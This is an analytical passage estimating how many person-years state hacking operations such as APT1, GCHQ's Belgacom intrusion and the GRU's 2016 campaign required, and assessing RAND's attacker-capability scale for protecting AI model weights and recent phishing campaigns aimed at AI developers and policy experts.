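Another way to estimate effort is to divide the size of a group's staff by its number of victims. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) allows this for a group of military hackers that Mandiant had seen break into 141 organisations over seven years.

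The report contains two staff estimates. Mandiant estimated that Unit 61398, the military unit it believed was behind APT1, had hundreds and perhaps thousands of staff, based on the size of its premises, which included a 12-storey building in Shanghai. It estimated from the group's servers that at least dozens and potentially hundreds of operators carried out APT1's intrusions. The second estimate is the one to use for operator-years, since the unit's other staff would have included support workers, such as "industry experts" who passed requests for information on to the operators, much as Su Bin did for UC1.

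With 50 operators working full time for all seven years, the average per victim is:

50 × 7 ÷ 141 = about 2.5 operator-years

With 200 operators, the average is about 10. If the whole operation needed only 25 people, as the Internet Governance Project's reply to Mandiant suggested, the average is 1.2, including support staff.

These averages are probably too high because they assume constant staff. Mandiant based its estimate on the servers APT1 was using around 2013, and the group may have been much smaller in 2006. If it grew steadily from zero to 50 operators, it would have used half as much labour, or about 1.2 operator-years per victim.

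Counting victims that Mandiant did not see lowers the average further. Dell SecureWorks, another security company, found more of them, and Dark Reading put the total at hundreds of companies or more. With 300 victims, the average would be 1.2 operator-years per victim for 50 operators and 4.7 for 200 operators. With 1,000 victims, the averages would be 0.35 and 1.4. But Mandiant thought it had seen only a small fraction of APT1's activity, so it may have missed servers and operators as well as victims. If it missed the same share of operators as of victims, the average stays the same.

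Mandiant's record of logins gives a rough check on the number of operators. Between January 2011 and January 2013, it confirmed 1,905 logins by APT1 to the group's servers using Remote Desktop, a program for controlling another computer. That is fewer than three a day. Fifty operators would each have logged in about once every 19 days, far too seldom for people working full time. So either Mandiant saw only a small part of their activity, as it believed, or there were fewer operators than it thought. We can't tell which from the number of logins, because operators could also reach their servers in other ways.

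A few priority targets may have taken a large share of APT1's effort, so a typical victim may have received less than the average of 2.5 operator-years. APT1 kept its access for an average of 356 days, but at one victim it stayed for 1,764 days, nearly five times as long. Assuming effort was proportional to length of stay, that victim received about 12 operator-years if APT1 had 50 operators, or about 49 if it had 200. Mandiant writes that APT1 periodically returned to its victims' networks over months or years, so it may have done no work during much of a long stay.

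The group could also have divided its labour less evenly than the lengths of its stays suggest. Suppose that ten priority victims received half of all the labour and the other 131 shared the rest:

| Operators in APT1 | Average over 141 victims | Each of ten priority victims | Each of the other 131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 operator-years | 17.5 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 9.9 operator-years | 70 | 5.3 |

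The figures of ten victims and half of the labour are invented, but APT1 probably did concentrate its effort on some victims. In January 2011 alone, it broke into at least 17 new victims in ten industries, and it can hardly have studied each of them closely in the first month after breaking in.

A priority target may also have received labour from others among the more than 20 groups that Mandiant had traced to China by 2013.

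## What other states have spent on a single target

Mandiant had to guess how many people worked for APT1, but outsiders can read the hackers' planning papers for some American and British operations. Those papers were among the many secret files that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists in 2013. The NSA intercepts communications and hacks networks abroad, and GCHQ does the same for Britain. American prosecutors have also described what individual officers did in a Russian operation.

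### GCHQ and Belgacom

In 2011 GCHQ broke into Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecom company, in what it called Operation Socialist. GCHQ was mainly interested in the people whose calls and data passed through the company. A Belgacom subsidiary ran one of the world's largest roaming hubs, used to connect the phones of foreign visitors. The Intercept (2015) found in Snowden's files that GCHQ wanted to spy on targets travelling in Europe and to tap the links between Belgacom and its partners abroad.

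GCHQ's *Mobile Networks in My NOC World* (2014), a 2011 slide presentation that journalists later published, lists the team. It had an operations manager, trainee managers, network analysts from three sites, operators from two, and analysts from two sites of a unit called JTRIG. It also had a data miner, an open-source specialist, a protocol analyst, a tasking coordinator and two technical experts. The team had at least 16 people, counting one per site and two trainees, and only two of those 16 were operators. GCHQ may have sent several people from each site, but the room it set aside for such teams had ten analyst desktops, so the total was probably not many times higher.

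Each operator-year at Belgacom took about seven years of support, compared with one in the invented example of three teams. The analysts did much of the work before any operator entered the network. They searched GCHQ's store of intercepted internet traffic for Belgacom's engineers and picked out three. GCHQ then adapted an existing attack to work through a fake LinkedIn page. By the end of the project, the operators had access to six computers used by engineers and support staff and two at the edge of the network. Investigators later found infections on more than 120 of Belgacom's systems.

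The first surge of work took place between January and March 2011, according to a quarterly review by GCHQ (2014). Analysts were still mapping the internal network and advising on which devices to take over between July and September, according to the review for that quarter (GCHQ, 2014). GCHQ's last review of the year describes a second surge with contributors from other areas.

If 16 people worked full time for two quarters, they put in 8 person-years. The total falls to 2.7 if each surge lasted only a month, and rises to 16 if the whole team stayed for all of 2011. Belgacom did not discover the intrusion until June 2013. Two people collecting data full time from January 2012 until GCHQ began deleting its malware in August 2013 would add 3.3 person-years.

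These totals leave out the cost of the malware, known as Regin. Researchers also found it in telecom networks, governments and research organisations in countries such as Germany, Iran and Russia, so only part of its development cost should be counted toward the Belgacom operation. The totals also leave out the interception system that let GCHQ find the engineers, which must have cost far more than the intrusion.

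Belgacom was one of three special projects that GCHQ set up because its work on mobile networks had made too little progress. Priority status gave the team first call on operators, developers and even lawyers. A team of about this size is therefore what GCHQ assembled for a target it badly wanted.

Belgacom probably spent much more on its defence than GCHQ spent on the team. It replaced thousands of computers and committed more than $55 million to better security, according to The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018). GCHQ's 16 person-years would have cost $3.2 million at $200,000 each, which is a guess.

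### The NSA and Huawei

In early 2009 the NSA started an operation called Shotgiant against Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker. IEEE Spectrum reports that by 2010 the agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations (TAO), had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen.

The NSA said in a slide presentation with speaker's notes that it wanted to find out whether Huawei was spying for the Chinese government. It also wanted to learn how to exploit Huawei's products, because many of its other targets used them, and to reach networks in countries such as Iran, Afghanistan and Pakistan. In the notes, the NSA calls targeting Huawei a "big, messy task". It first set up an office dedicated to the company, then divided the work into the company, its technology, and the places where customers had installed it.

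According to Der Spiegel's *Targeting Huawei* (2014), NSA hackers copied a list of 1,400 customers, internal training documents and the source code of some products. Huawei sent all its employees' email through one office in Shenzhen, which let the NSA read a large share of it. In an internal document, the NSA complained of having "so much data that we don't know what to do with it". By then it had too few people to read the material, so more hackers would have added little.

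Nobody has published a staff count for Shotgiant. The office and the hackers together could have numbered between five and fifty people, or 10 to 100 person-years over two years. The FBI and the White House intelligence coordinator also took part, so some of the labour came from outside the NSA.

The NSA had enough staff for the higher figure. SecureWorld (2022) puts TAO's staff at more than 2,000, and fifty people would be about 2.5 per cent of that. But TAO had many other targets. If 2,000 people had divided their time equally among the 231 offensive operations that American services carried out in 2011, each operation would have received less than nine person-years.

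### Twelve Russian officers

In July 2018 prosecutors charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, with interfering in the 2016 American election. *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (US Department of Justice, 2018) is unusual among hacking indictments because it gives nearly every defendant's job. Prosecutors charged eleven of the twelve with hacking the Democratic Party and publishing what they stole.

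Nine of these eleven belonged to Unit 26165, which did the hacking and was commanded by Viktor Netyksho. One department, under Boris Antonov and his assistant Dmitriy Badin, sent deceptive emails and broke into networks. Its officers Ivan Yermakov and Aleksey Lukashev did this work themselves. Another department, under Sergey Morgachev, made and managed malware. Nikolay Kozachek developed and customised the main program, X-Agent, Pavel Yershov helped test it, and Artem Malyshev monitored the copies inside the Democrats' networks. The other two officers came from Unit 74455, which helped publish the stolen documents and ran some of the servers and social media accounts.

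The operation lasted from March to November 2016. Eleven people working full time for those nine months would have put in about 8 person-years. Counting only Yermakov and Lukashev as operators gives 1.5 operator-years, and adding Kozachek and Malyshev, who logged in to watch employees' screens and keystrokes, gives 3.

The indictment also describes individual working days. On 14 April the hackers watched one employee's computer over eight hours. On 20 June, after a security company had disabled X-Agent, they spent more than seven hours trying to reconnect to it and failed. The eviction made extra work for them but didn't stop them. One copy of the malware survived in the Democratic National Committee's network until October, and in September the hackers copied some of the committee's cloud systems.

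More than these eleven people were probably involved. Six of them were commanders or supervisors, which would leave five to do everything else, and prosecutors also refer to unnamed conspirators. But the eleven did not all work full time on the Democrats. The US Department of Justice later charged Yermakov, Malyshev and Badin in a separate hacking case. Their work on the Democrats also covered three organisations and more than 300 people who worked for or with those organisations.

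The officers laundered a little over $95,000 to pay for servers and other costs, according to the US Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses*. Salaries for 8 person-years would have cost several times as much at American rates, though probably less in Russia. The case has not gone to trial.

### Kaspersky Lab

More than one foreign service has targeted Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, if the usual attributions are right. In early spring 2015, the company found hackers in its network. Kaspersky said their malware, which it named Duqu 2.0, used up to three zero-days. Its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, believed the hackers were studying the company's research and how it detected malware, according to Dark Reading's *Duqu 2.0 Attack On Kaspersky Lab Opens Chilling New Chapter*.

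IBTimes UK's *Duqu 2 malware uncovered* quotes Kaspersky's estimate that developing and maintaining the malware cost about $50 million. Kaspersky had just admitted that it had been breached, and a high estimate would make the breach less embarrassing. At $250,000 per person-year, which is again a guess, $50 million would be 200 person-years. But the hackers also used the malware on targets linked to the international talks on Iran's nuclear programme. If a tenth of the cost is assigned to the Kaspersky attack, the company drew 20 person-years of effort.

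In June 2023 Kaspersky announced that somebody had hacked the iPhones of several dozen of its employees in a campaign it called Operation Triangulation. The oldest traces dated from 2019, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *Operation Triangulation* (2023). Russia's security service, the FSB, accused the NSA of infecting thousands of iPhones with Apple's help, according to CyberScoop's *Russian government accuses Apple of colluding with NSA in iPhone spy operation*. Fortune (2023) reported that Apple denied helping any government and that the NSA declined to comment.

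Kaspersky did not name a country in either case. Many researchers attribute Duqu 2.0 to Israel. If they and the FSB are both right, two states spent years on one company, and its defenders had to deal with both efforts even if neither state knew about the other. The amount of labour is unclear, but someone had to read the many messages that several dozen employees' hacked phones sent back over four years.

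### The claim of 1,000 engineers at SolarWinds

The staffing estimate for the Russian attack through SolarWinds' software updates is much larger. In February 2021 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on *60 Minutes* that the company estimated "certainly more than 1,000" engineers had worked on the attacks (SiliconANGLE, 2021). He repeated the estimate to a Senate committee later that month, according to Route Fifty's *At least 1,000 engineers worked on supply chain hack, tech exec says* (2021).

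Smith said Microsoft reached the figure by estimating how much work went into each attack and asking its own engineers, according to a journalist's summary quoted by the security blog Errata Security (2021). The blog accepts that Microsoft would need 1,000 engineers to replicate the attacks, but argues that a large company needs ten times the effort to replicate anything, so the real number was probably below 100.

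The blog's factor of ten is a rule of thumb, no better measured than Smith's figure of a thousand. The blog's objection is still a good one, because Smith's method measures how Microsoft works rather than how Russian intelligence does. A small team that designs its own attack doesn't need to document it, make it work for millions of customers or get approval from other departments.

Smith's headcount is also not enough to calculate the total effort, because he did not say how long each person worked. A thousand people would put in about 19 person-years in a week and 1,000 in a year. The attack affected nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, so even 1,000 person-years would average about nine per victim. SolarWinds' chief executive told NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* that up to 18,000 customers may have downloaded the malicious code but far fewer were affected. The hackers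 needed to do little or no work on the customers who weren't affected.

Microsoft also had a reason to give a high estimate of the attackers' numbers, since customers will more readily forgive a supplier beaten by a thousand engineers. ProPublica, which later investigated Microsoft's security failings, notes that the US panel that examined the Storm-0558 intrusion found the company's security culture inadequate. Smith's firmest number was for the 500 engineers Microsoft had assigned to investigate the SolarWinds attack.

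### China's accusations against the NSA

China has published accusations of its own, with figures that look more exact. In September 2022 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused TAO of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aeronautical and space research. Global Times (2022), a Chinese state newspaper, reported 41 types of hacking tool, more than 1,100 "attack links" and over 90 sequences of commands. An article carried by Mammoth Times adds that investigators found 13 people who directly launched the attacks and more than 60 contracts that covered them.

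The figure of 13 people would be the most useful if it were reliable, and it is close to the size of the teams in the Belgacom and Russian cases. But the article gives no period for their work, so the figure can't be converted into person-years. The number of tools is a poor guide to labour, because an investigator can count one large program as one tool or as twenty. The scale of the attack is also unclear. Hong Kong Free Press (2022) links the claim that TAO took control of tens of thousands of devices to the university's networks, whereas The Stack lists the devices separately from the university breach.

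Chinese investigators blamed the NSA based on internet addresses, the timing of incidents, keyboard input, human errors and the tools used, according to SecurityWeek's *How China Pinned University Cyberattacks on NSA Hackers*. Western companies use much the same kinds of evidence against Chinese groups. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2022) reports that some researchers had doubts because one of the tools was more than ten years old and had leaked more than five years earlier. Anyone, including the NSA, could have used it by then.

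The code name in the Mammoth Times article, "shotXXXX" with the second half masked, resembles Shotgiant. The NSA may give related operations similar names, but anyone who had read about the Snowden files could also have invented the name.

In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. The ministry claimed that the NSA had used 42 tools in an operation that began in 2022, according to the Associated Press' *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025). Efficient Ops' *NSA‑Backed Attack on China’s Time‑keeping Center* summarises the Chinese technical report, which says the attackers used an early version of one program between August 2023 and March 2024. If these dates are accurate, the attackers targeted one institution for about two years. The published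 figures do not show how many people they needed.

The MSS employs many of the hackers whom the United States accuses, so it benefits from presenting the NSA as the greater offender. The accusations may still be true. The NSA did hack Huawei, and a military research university and a national time service are plausible targets. But no outsider can check the staff count, so it should not change an estimate of how many people an operation takes.

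### How well these cases fit China

| Operation | People | Period | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCHQ against Belgacom | At least 16 | Two surges in 2011, with some work between them | 3 to 16 person-years in 2011, plus shared tools |
| NSA against Huawei | No count; 5 to 50 assumed | At least 2009 to 2010 | 10 to 100 person-years |
| GRU against the Democratic Party | 11 named officers | March to November 2016 | Up to 8 person-years for those named |
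| Russian hackers in the SolarWinds attack | Fewer than 100 or more than 1,000 | Not stated | Up to 1,000 person-years or so, across more than 100 victims |
| NSA against Northwestern Polytechnical, as alleged by China | 13 | Not stated | Unknown |

The two best-documented operations each took between a few and about 15 person-years. Shotgiant may have taken more, because the NSA set up an office devoted to Huawei. A rich service that badly wants something could therefore plausibly spend a few dozen person-years on a single company. None of these records documents hundreds of person-years, but Snowden's files stop in 2013, and he may not have had access to files on the most sensitive operations.

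Chinese services may need more operator-years and fewer analysts than GCHQ used against Belgacom. GCHQ needed few operators because it could already read much of the internet traffic around the company. A provincial MSS bureau probably has no comparable store of European or American traffic, so its hackers would have to find the right engineers through leaked passwords, deceptive emails or long searches inside the network.

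British rules also limited how many teams could pursue one company. According to The Intercept, a senior official must approve any GCHQ hack of a foreign organisation, and the foreign secretary must sometimes approve sensitive ones. The Russian officers worked in two units of one service, on a timetable determined by an election. Chinese contractors have more freedom, and i-Soon sometimes hacked victims before it had a customer for the data.

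Several Chinese bureaus could therefore each pay a contractor to hack the same company without anyone deciding how much effort to spend in total. Five teams of four operators working full time for two years would put in 40 operator-years, with each bureau paying for only eight. The teams would duplicate much of each other's work, so they might learn less than one well-run team with half the labour, but the company would have to keep all five out. If the contractors divided their time among as many customers as i-Soon did, each team might spend only a tenth of its time on the company, for a total of four operator-years.

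## RAND's estimate of the largest operations

None of the operations described so far clearly took more than about 100 person-years, and most took far fewer. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) published a scale that goes much higher. The report examines how AI companies could stop attackers from copying their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

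### The definitions

RAND sorts operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The first two describe a single hacker who spends several days and up to $1,000 (OC1), or several weeks and up to $10,000 (OC2). A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces all five definitions unchanged.

OC3 operations are at most about as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million. They have major attack infrastructure but start without access to the victim. RAND also puts insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, in this category. They have fewer resources but much more access, and stopping them takes a similar investment.

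RAND compares an OC4 operation to the work of 100 people who spend a year and up to $10 million on it. Their skills include hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, and they have vast infrastructure and state powers such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The top states can carry out more than 100 such operations a year.

RAND's OC5 category covers the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND estimates that such an operation has 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on it. They also have infrastructure and access that the state has developed over decades.

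RAND does not say how long "several months" or "years" are, so the table assumes six months and three years.

| Category | People | Time | Maximum budget | Person-years | Budget per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 10 | Six months (assumed) | $1 million | 5 | $200,000 |
| OC4 | 100 | One year | $10 million | 100 | $100,000 |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Three years (assumed) | $1 billion | 3,000 | About $333,000 |

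On these assumptions, OC5 has 30 times the labour and 100 times the money of OC4. OC5 comes to 2,000 person-years at $500,000 each if "years" means two years, or 5,000 person-years at $200,000 each if it means five.

The OC4 budget looks small for 100 people. At $200,000 each a year, the guess used above for GCHQ's staff, their pay alone would come to $20 million, twice the budget's maximum. At 300,000 yuan (about $48,000 in 2012), the guess for Su Bin's partners, it would come to $4.8 million. RAND's headcount and budget therefore fit a Chinese operation better than a British or American one, unless RAND meant the budget to exclude ordinary salaries.

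It is also unclear whether each top state can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year or whether that is the total for all of them. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the 2024 report's lead author spoke of some extremely capable nations doing 100 of these every year. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario about the future of AI, gives the figure as a global total. A state that ran 100 full-size operations a year would need 10,000 people and $1 billion. If five states shared the 100 equally, each would need 2,000 people and $200 million.

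### Capability rather than headcount

The definitions compare what operations can do and don't include counts of the people any service has assigned to a target. Each category covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a team of the stated size, so an operation with 200 people could belong in OC5 if they were good enough.

GCHQ's operation against Belgacom took an estimated 3 to 16 person-years in 2011, which is closer to OC3 than to the 100 person-years of OC4. But it was probably OC4 by capability, because GCHQ could draw on intercepted internet traffic, one of the state powers in the OC4 definition.

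Later accounts often lose this distinction. *AI 2027* describes OC5 as a team of about 1,000 individuals, which turns the comparison into a staff count. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps the word "comparable" but drops "less capable than", which makes the top of the range the typical case. Nevo was even less precise in the interview, where he gave dozens of people for OC3, hundreds for OC4 and possibly thousands for OC5. These are several times the written figures, and he offered no new evidence for them, so the written definitions are the better guide.

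Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that the categories apply to operations, not to the groups behind them. The same service can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. Knowing that the MSS is interested in a company therefore does not tell its defenders which category to prepare for. They also need to know how high a priority the company is for the ministry.

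### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable models, and eight of these employees were senior security staff. The rest were six government information security specialists, six security industry experts, four independent AI experts and two insider threat specialists. Most of the experts probably knew more about defending a company than about how an intelligence service staffs an attack.

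RAND developed the five categories in consultation with these experts and describes them as thresholds along a continuum. It then listed 38 methods of attack and asked how feasible each was for each category, on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts gave scores, commented on draft results and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. The published scores are a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

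The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They scored methods of attack, such as listening to a computer's electrical emissions or planting an employee, so even full agreement would not have confirmed that a top operation is comparable to 1,000 people. The staff figures rise from 10 to 100 to 1,000, which suggests that RAND chose round orders of magnitude.

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that there is "huge uncertainty" about the higher categories. Some experts thought standard industry practice would stop even the most capable state, while others thought no physically possible defense would. Nevo thinks the first view is clearly wrong because there are enough known breaches to disprove it. He thinks the second is slightly overstated because states have sometimes failed to get information they wanted.

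To indicate the scale of state hacking, RAND cites several national figures:

- American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.
- The US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and another $2.6 billion to training.
- A statement by the FBI's director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers.
- North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations.

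By these figures, the largest states have the people and money for an OC5 operation. A thousand people would be about one in 175 of China's supposed hackers. A billion dollars over three years is $333 million a year, or 9 per cent of the Pentagon's 2020 allocation. That yearly sum would be 42 to 83 per cent of the yearly budget for North Korea, which therefore seems unlikely to run an OC5 operation.

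None of the figures shows that a state has concentrated that much effort on one target. The NSA's main hacking unit had enough staff for an average of less than nine person-years on each of the 231 American operations, so most were probably much smaller than the OC4 maximum.

### The security levels

For each category of attack, RAND defines a matching level of defence, from SL1 to SL5:

| Level | Definition | Independent layers of security |
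|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Two |
| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state institutions (OC4) | Four |
| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top institutions (OC5) | Eight |

RAND promises less at higher security levels. An SL3 system should likely stop the attackers it is meant for, but RAND says only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to stop most operations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, criticizes RAND for defining the attacker in numbers without giving a probability for "likely".

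That probability matters to a company that draws repeated attacks. Suppose a company faces ten OC4 operations, and its chances of stopping each one are independent. Its chance of stopping all ten is about 60 per cent if "likely" means 95 per cent, but only about 0.6 per cent if "likely" means 60 per cent.

The levels also require very different amounts of work from the defender. At SL3, a company restricts access to the weights and runs a programme to detect insiders. At SL4, it has to enforce security at the most critical points in hardware, not just software. At SL5, it has to keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except when customers are using the model. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

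Two documents from 2026 suggest that this has not changed much. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms cannot provide SL5 on their own, because it needs secure sites and help from counterintelligence agencies. Its benefits also go largely to society, so a company has less reason to pay for it. Thiergart and colleagues take RAND's OC5 figures as the threat to defend against in their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

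Brass, apparently the lead author of RAND's 2026 report, wrote in a comment on LessWrong that a company that stops at SL4 should expect OC5 attackers, who run the largest operations, to steal its weights if they make that a top priority. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so it adds no evidence that any state would make such an effort.

### Would a 1,000-person operation become public?

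No public case of hacking against a company has good evidence that 1,000 people took part. Microsoft's estimate for the SolarWinds attack is the only one of that size, and it is disputed. The highest estimate above for work on a single company's products is 106 person-years, for Sophos, which is about 1/28 of what an OC5 operation would supply over three years.

RAND expects the public record to understate what states do. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is the best evidence for hidden operations, because these experts may have seen classified records. But outsiders can't check their account, and GCHQ's operation at Belgacom shows that a secret operation need not be large.

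RAND also writes that most advanced state hackers stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. It cites an earlier RAND study of zero-days, which is indirect evidence at best, because a flaw can stay secret for years without any one intrusion lasting that long. Mandiant's median for espionage intrusions is much shorter, at 122 days, but it covers only intrusions that somebody found.

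The lack of a public case proves little. Suppose the leading states start five OC5 operations a year and one in five targets a company, making ten against companies over a decade. If each has a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none will. If all 50 operations targeted companies, that chance would fall to about 8 per cent. The public record is consistent with a few such operations against companies, but harder to reconcile with many, unless nearly all of them stay secret. Even a public case might not reveal how many people took part.

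RAND's other argument is that a state can spread the cost of a software flaw over many operations. If a flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop and a state uses it in 20 operations, each one's share is $25,000, and the extra cost of the twentieth may be close to zero. An analyst who assumes that any attack using the flaw costs at least $500,000 could therefore overestimate the cost.

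China can also obtain software flaws without finding them itself. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese rules require any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country to report flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers. Capable states can also get a steady supply of flaws by breaking into the systems that researchers use to report them to software makers.

This makes top operations easier to afford, but it also weakens the case for the 1,000-person estimate. A service that already knows the flaws and has the tools and access needs fewer new staff for each target. An operation could therefore reach OC5 capability with a few hundred people, or fewer, because thousands of others did the groundwork for earlier operations.

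The evidence is better for another part of the OC5 definition, expertise years ahead of public knowledge. In the late 1980s, researchers published a powerful method of breaking codes called differential cryptanalysis. IBM later disclosed that it had known about the method since about the mid-1970s, more than ten years before it was published, and had discussed it with the NSA at the time. This example doesn't show how many people an operation needs.

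### How later work has used the scale

Later work has mostly adopted RAND's staff figures without testing them. Thiergart and colleagues thank Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, who is likely to know how large such operations get. That could count slightly in favour of the figures, but they also say that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse everything in the document.

Murray and colleagues used the scale to model the risk from hackers who have AI tools. Their examples for OC4 include Volt Typhoon and Sandworm, a Russian military group known for sabotage. For OC5 they chose espionage against a large aerospace and weapons contractor, with the Cloud Hopper campaign as the historical example.

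Cloud Hopper is a doubtful match for the OC5 staff figures. The hackers were in Hewlett Packard's networks for roughly seven years, so the campaign would have needed about 430 full-time staff to reach 3,000 person-years. The public record does not show nearly that many. The campaign also reached dozens of companies, so even 3,000 person-years would have been divided among them. Murray and colleagues warn that data on attackers' organisation and costs are sparse.

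RAND's use of a single scale is also open to question because, as RAND acknowledges, it combines funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure, which can vary separately. The scale could put 1,000 mediocre hackers in the same category as 50 excellent ones with an insider's help, although the first team has twenty times the labour. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compares the scale with other approaches, including one by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that separates individuals from groups and rates several skills independently.

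AI tools could widen that gap between labour and capability, because a small team with good tools may achieve what once took a large one. In seven of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios, the AI systems available in 2025 increased the estimated risk. OC5 espionage was one of the two exceptions. Its estimates came from language models simulating experts, which predicted that AI tools would hinder such skilled hackers. That prediction was about the tools of 2025, so it is a poor guide to the effect of better ones.

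RAND's 2026 report applies the scale to a different target, the methods and know-how that AI companies use to build better models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in May 2025 and consulted 20 experts, half of them in person. The experts assessed the attacker categories beforehand and rated how feasible various attack methods were for each. The final report lists 44 methods, six of them new. The category definitions did not change, but the ratings again did not test the number of people.

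The findings suggest that stealing an idea can take much less labour than stealing weights. An important idea may fit into a few sentences and many employees may know it, whereas weights can fill terabytes and a company can keep them on a few guarded servers. The experts worried most about human intelligence gathering, including from employees who reveal too much in casual conversation or at conferences. Even the least capable attackers could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

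A company can make its research harder to steal by dividing it into compartments and letting each employee see only what they need. At the fourth level of protection for ideas, a spy hired by the company should be able to reach only one compartment. An intelligence service that wanted the whole method for building a model would then have to recruit or place several people, or break into several systems.

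## State hacking aimed at AI developers so far

The known attempts to hack frontier AI developers are far smaller than the operations at the top of RAND's scale. One suspected Chinese group tried to hack OpenAI employees in 2024, and another has targeted people who work on AI policy. A few other cases involve insiders or job applicants. Chinese AI companies have put much more visible work into distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones.

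### OpenAI employees in 2024

In May 2024 an outside security team warned OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that hackers were sending its employees phishing emails (deceptive messages meant to steal passwords or install malware). OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) identifies the senders as SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group that had emerged in 2023. The group posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file that supposedly listed error messages. Opening the file would have installed a program that could take screenshots, copy files and run commands.

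OpenAI's filters stopped the emails to work addresses. The hackers also wrote to personal addresses, which a company's filters don't cover, but OpenAI says these attempts also failed.

Proofpoint, an email security company, had already published the case without naming OpenAI. According to its *Security Brief*, the hackers approached fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. They asked to be put in touch with technical staff, and Proofpoint thinks they probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. Proofpoint was cautious about identifying the hackers because its main evidence was traces of the Chinese language in their tools.

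Proofpoint first saw the malicious files on 8 May 2024, the same day Reuters reported American plans to restrict Chinese access to generative AI. Proofpoint also noted that such restrictions could give hackers a reason to steal the technology, but the hackers had almost certainly prepared the files before the story appeared.

The campaign took little work, since the malware was a variant of an old program and the file that installed it was nearly identical to one researchers had published in 2023. One operator could have done the work in a week, or 0.02 operator-years. Two operators working for a month would have spent 0.17 operator-years.

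The group also had targets besides OpenAI. Since November 2023, Proofpoint had seen it go after an American telecom company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body. OpenAI then found ChatGPT accounts that used the same servers as the phishing campaign. The people using those accounts wanted help breaking into a large carmaker's systems and asked which subjects would interest government employees.

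### Policy experts in 2026

On 1 October 2026 Proofpoint described a second group, which it calls TA419. The group had been trying to steal passwords from think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025, according to *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026).

In February 2026 the group posed as a senior employee of Anthropic, which develops Claude, and emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. The email asked for feedback on the military use of Claude, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). From 8 July the hackers posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. They invited experts to join a made-up advisory committee or to help with a Senate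 report on export controls. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake Microsoft login page that could capture a logged-in session even if the victim used two-factor authentication.

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes the July emails as several campaigns, but Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations, according to the Reuters story *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). Reuters identified one target, the former White House official Alex Engler, who thought the email felt slightly off and checked with others in the field. The press coverage doesn't mention any account takeovers.

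Proofpoint concluded that the choice of targets suggested an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". The campaign is therefore little evidence of how much effort state hackers direct at Anthropic. The hackers used the company's name as bait, and no public account suggests that they tried to enter its network. They may still have hoped to learn about developers indirectly, since people who advise on AI policy also correspond with AI companies.

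Proofpoint linked TA419 to China through its malware, servers and targets. The targets are weak evidence because other countries also want to know what Washington plans to do about AI. Hmaidi warned of this problem with attribution in general. China's embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

### Insiders and job applicants

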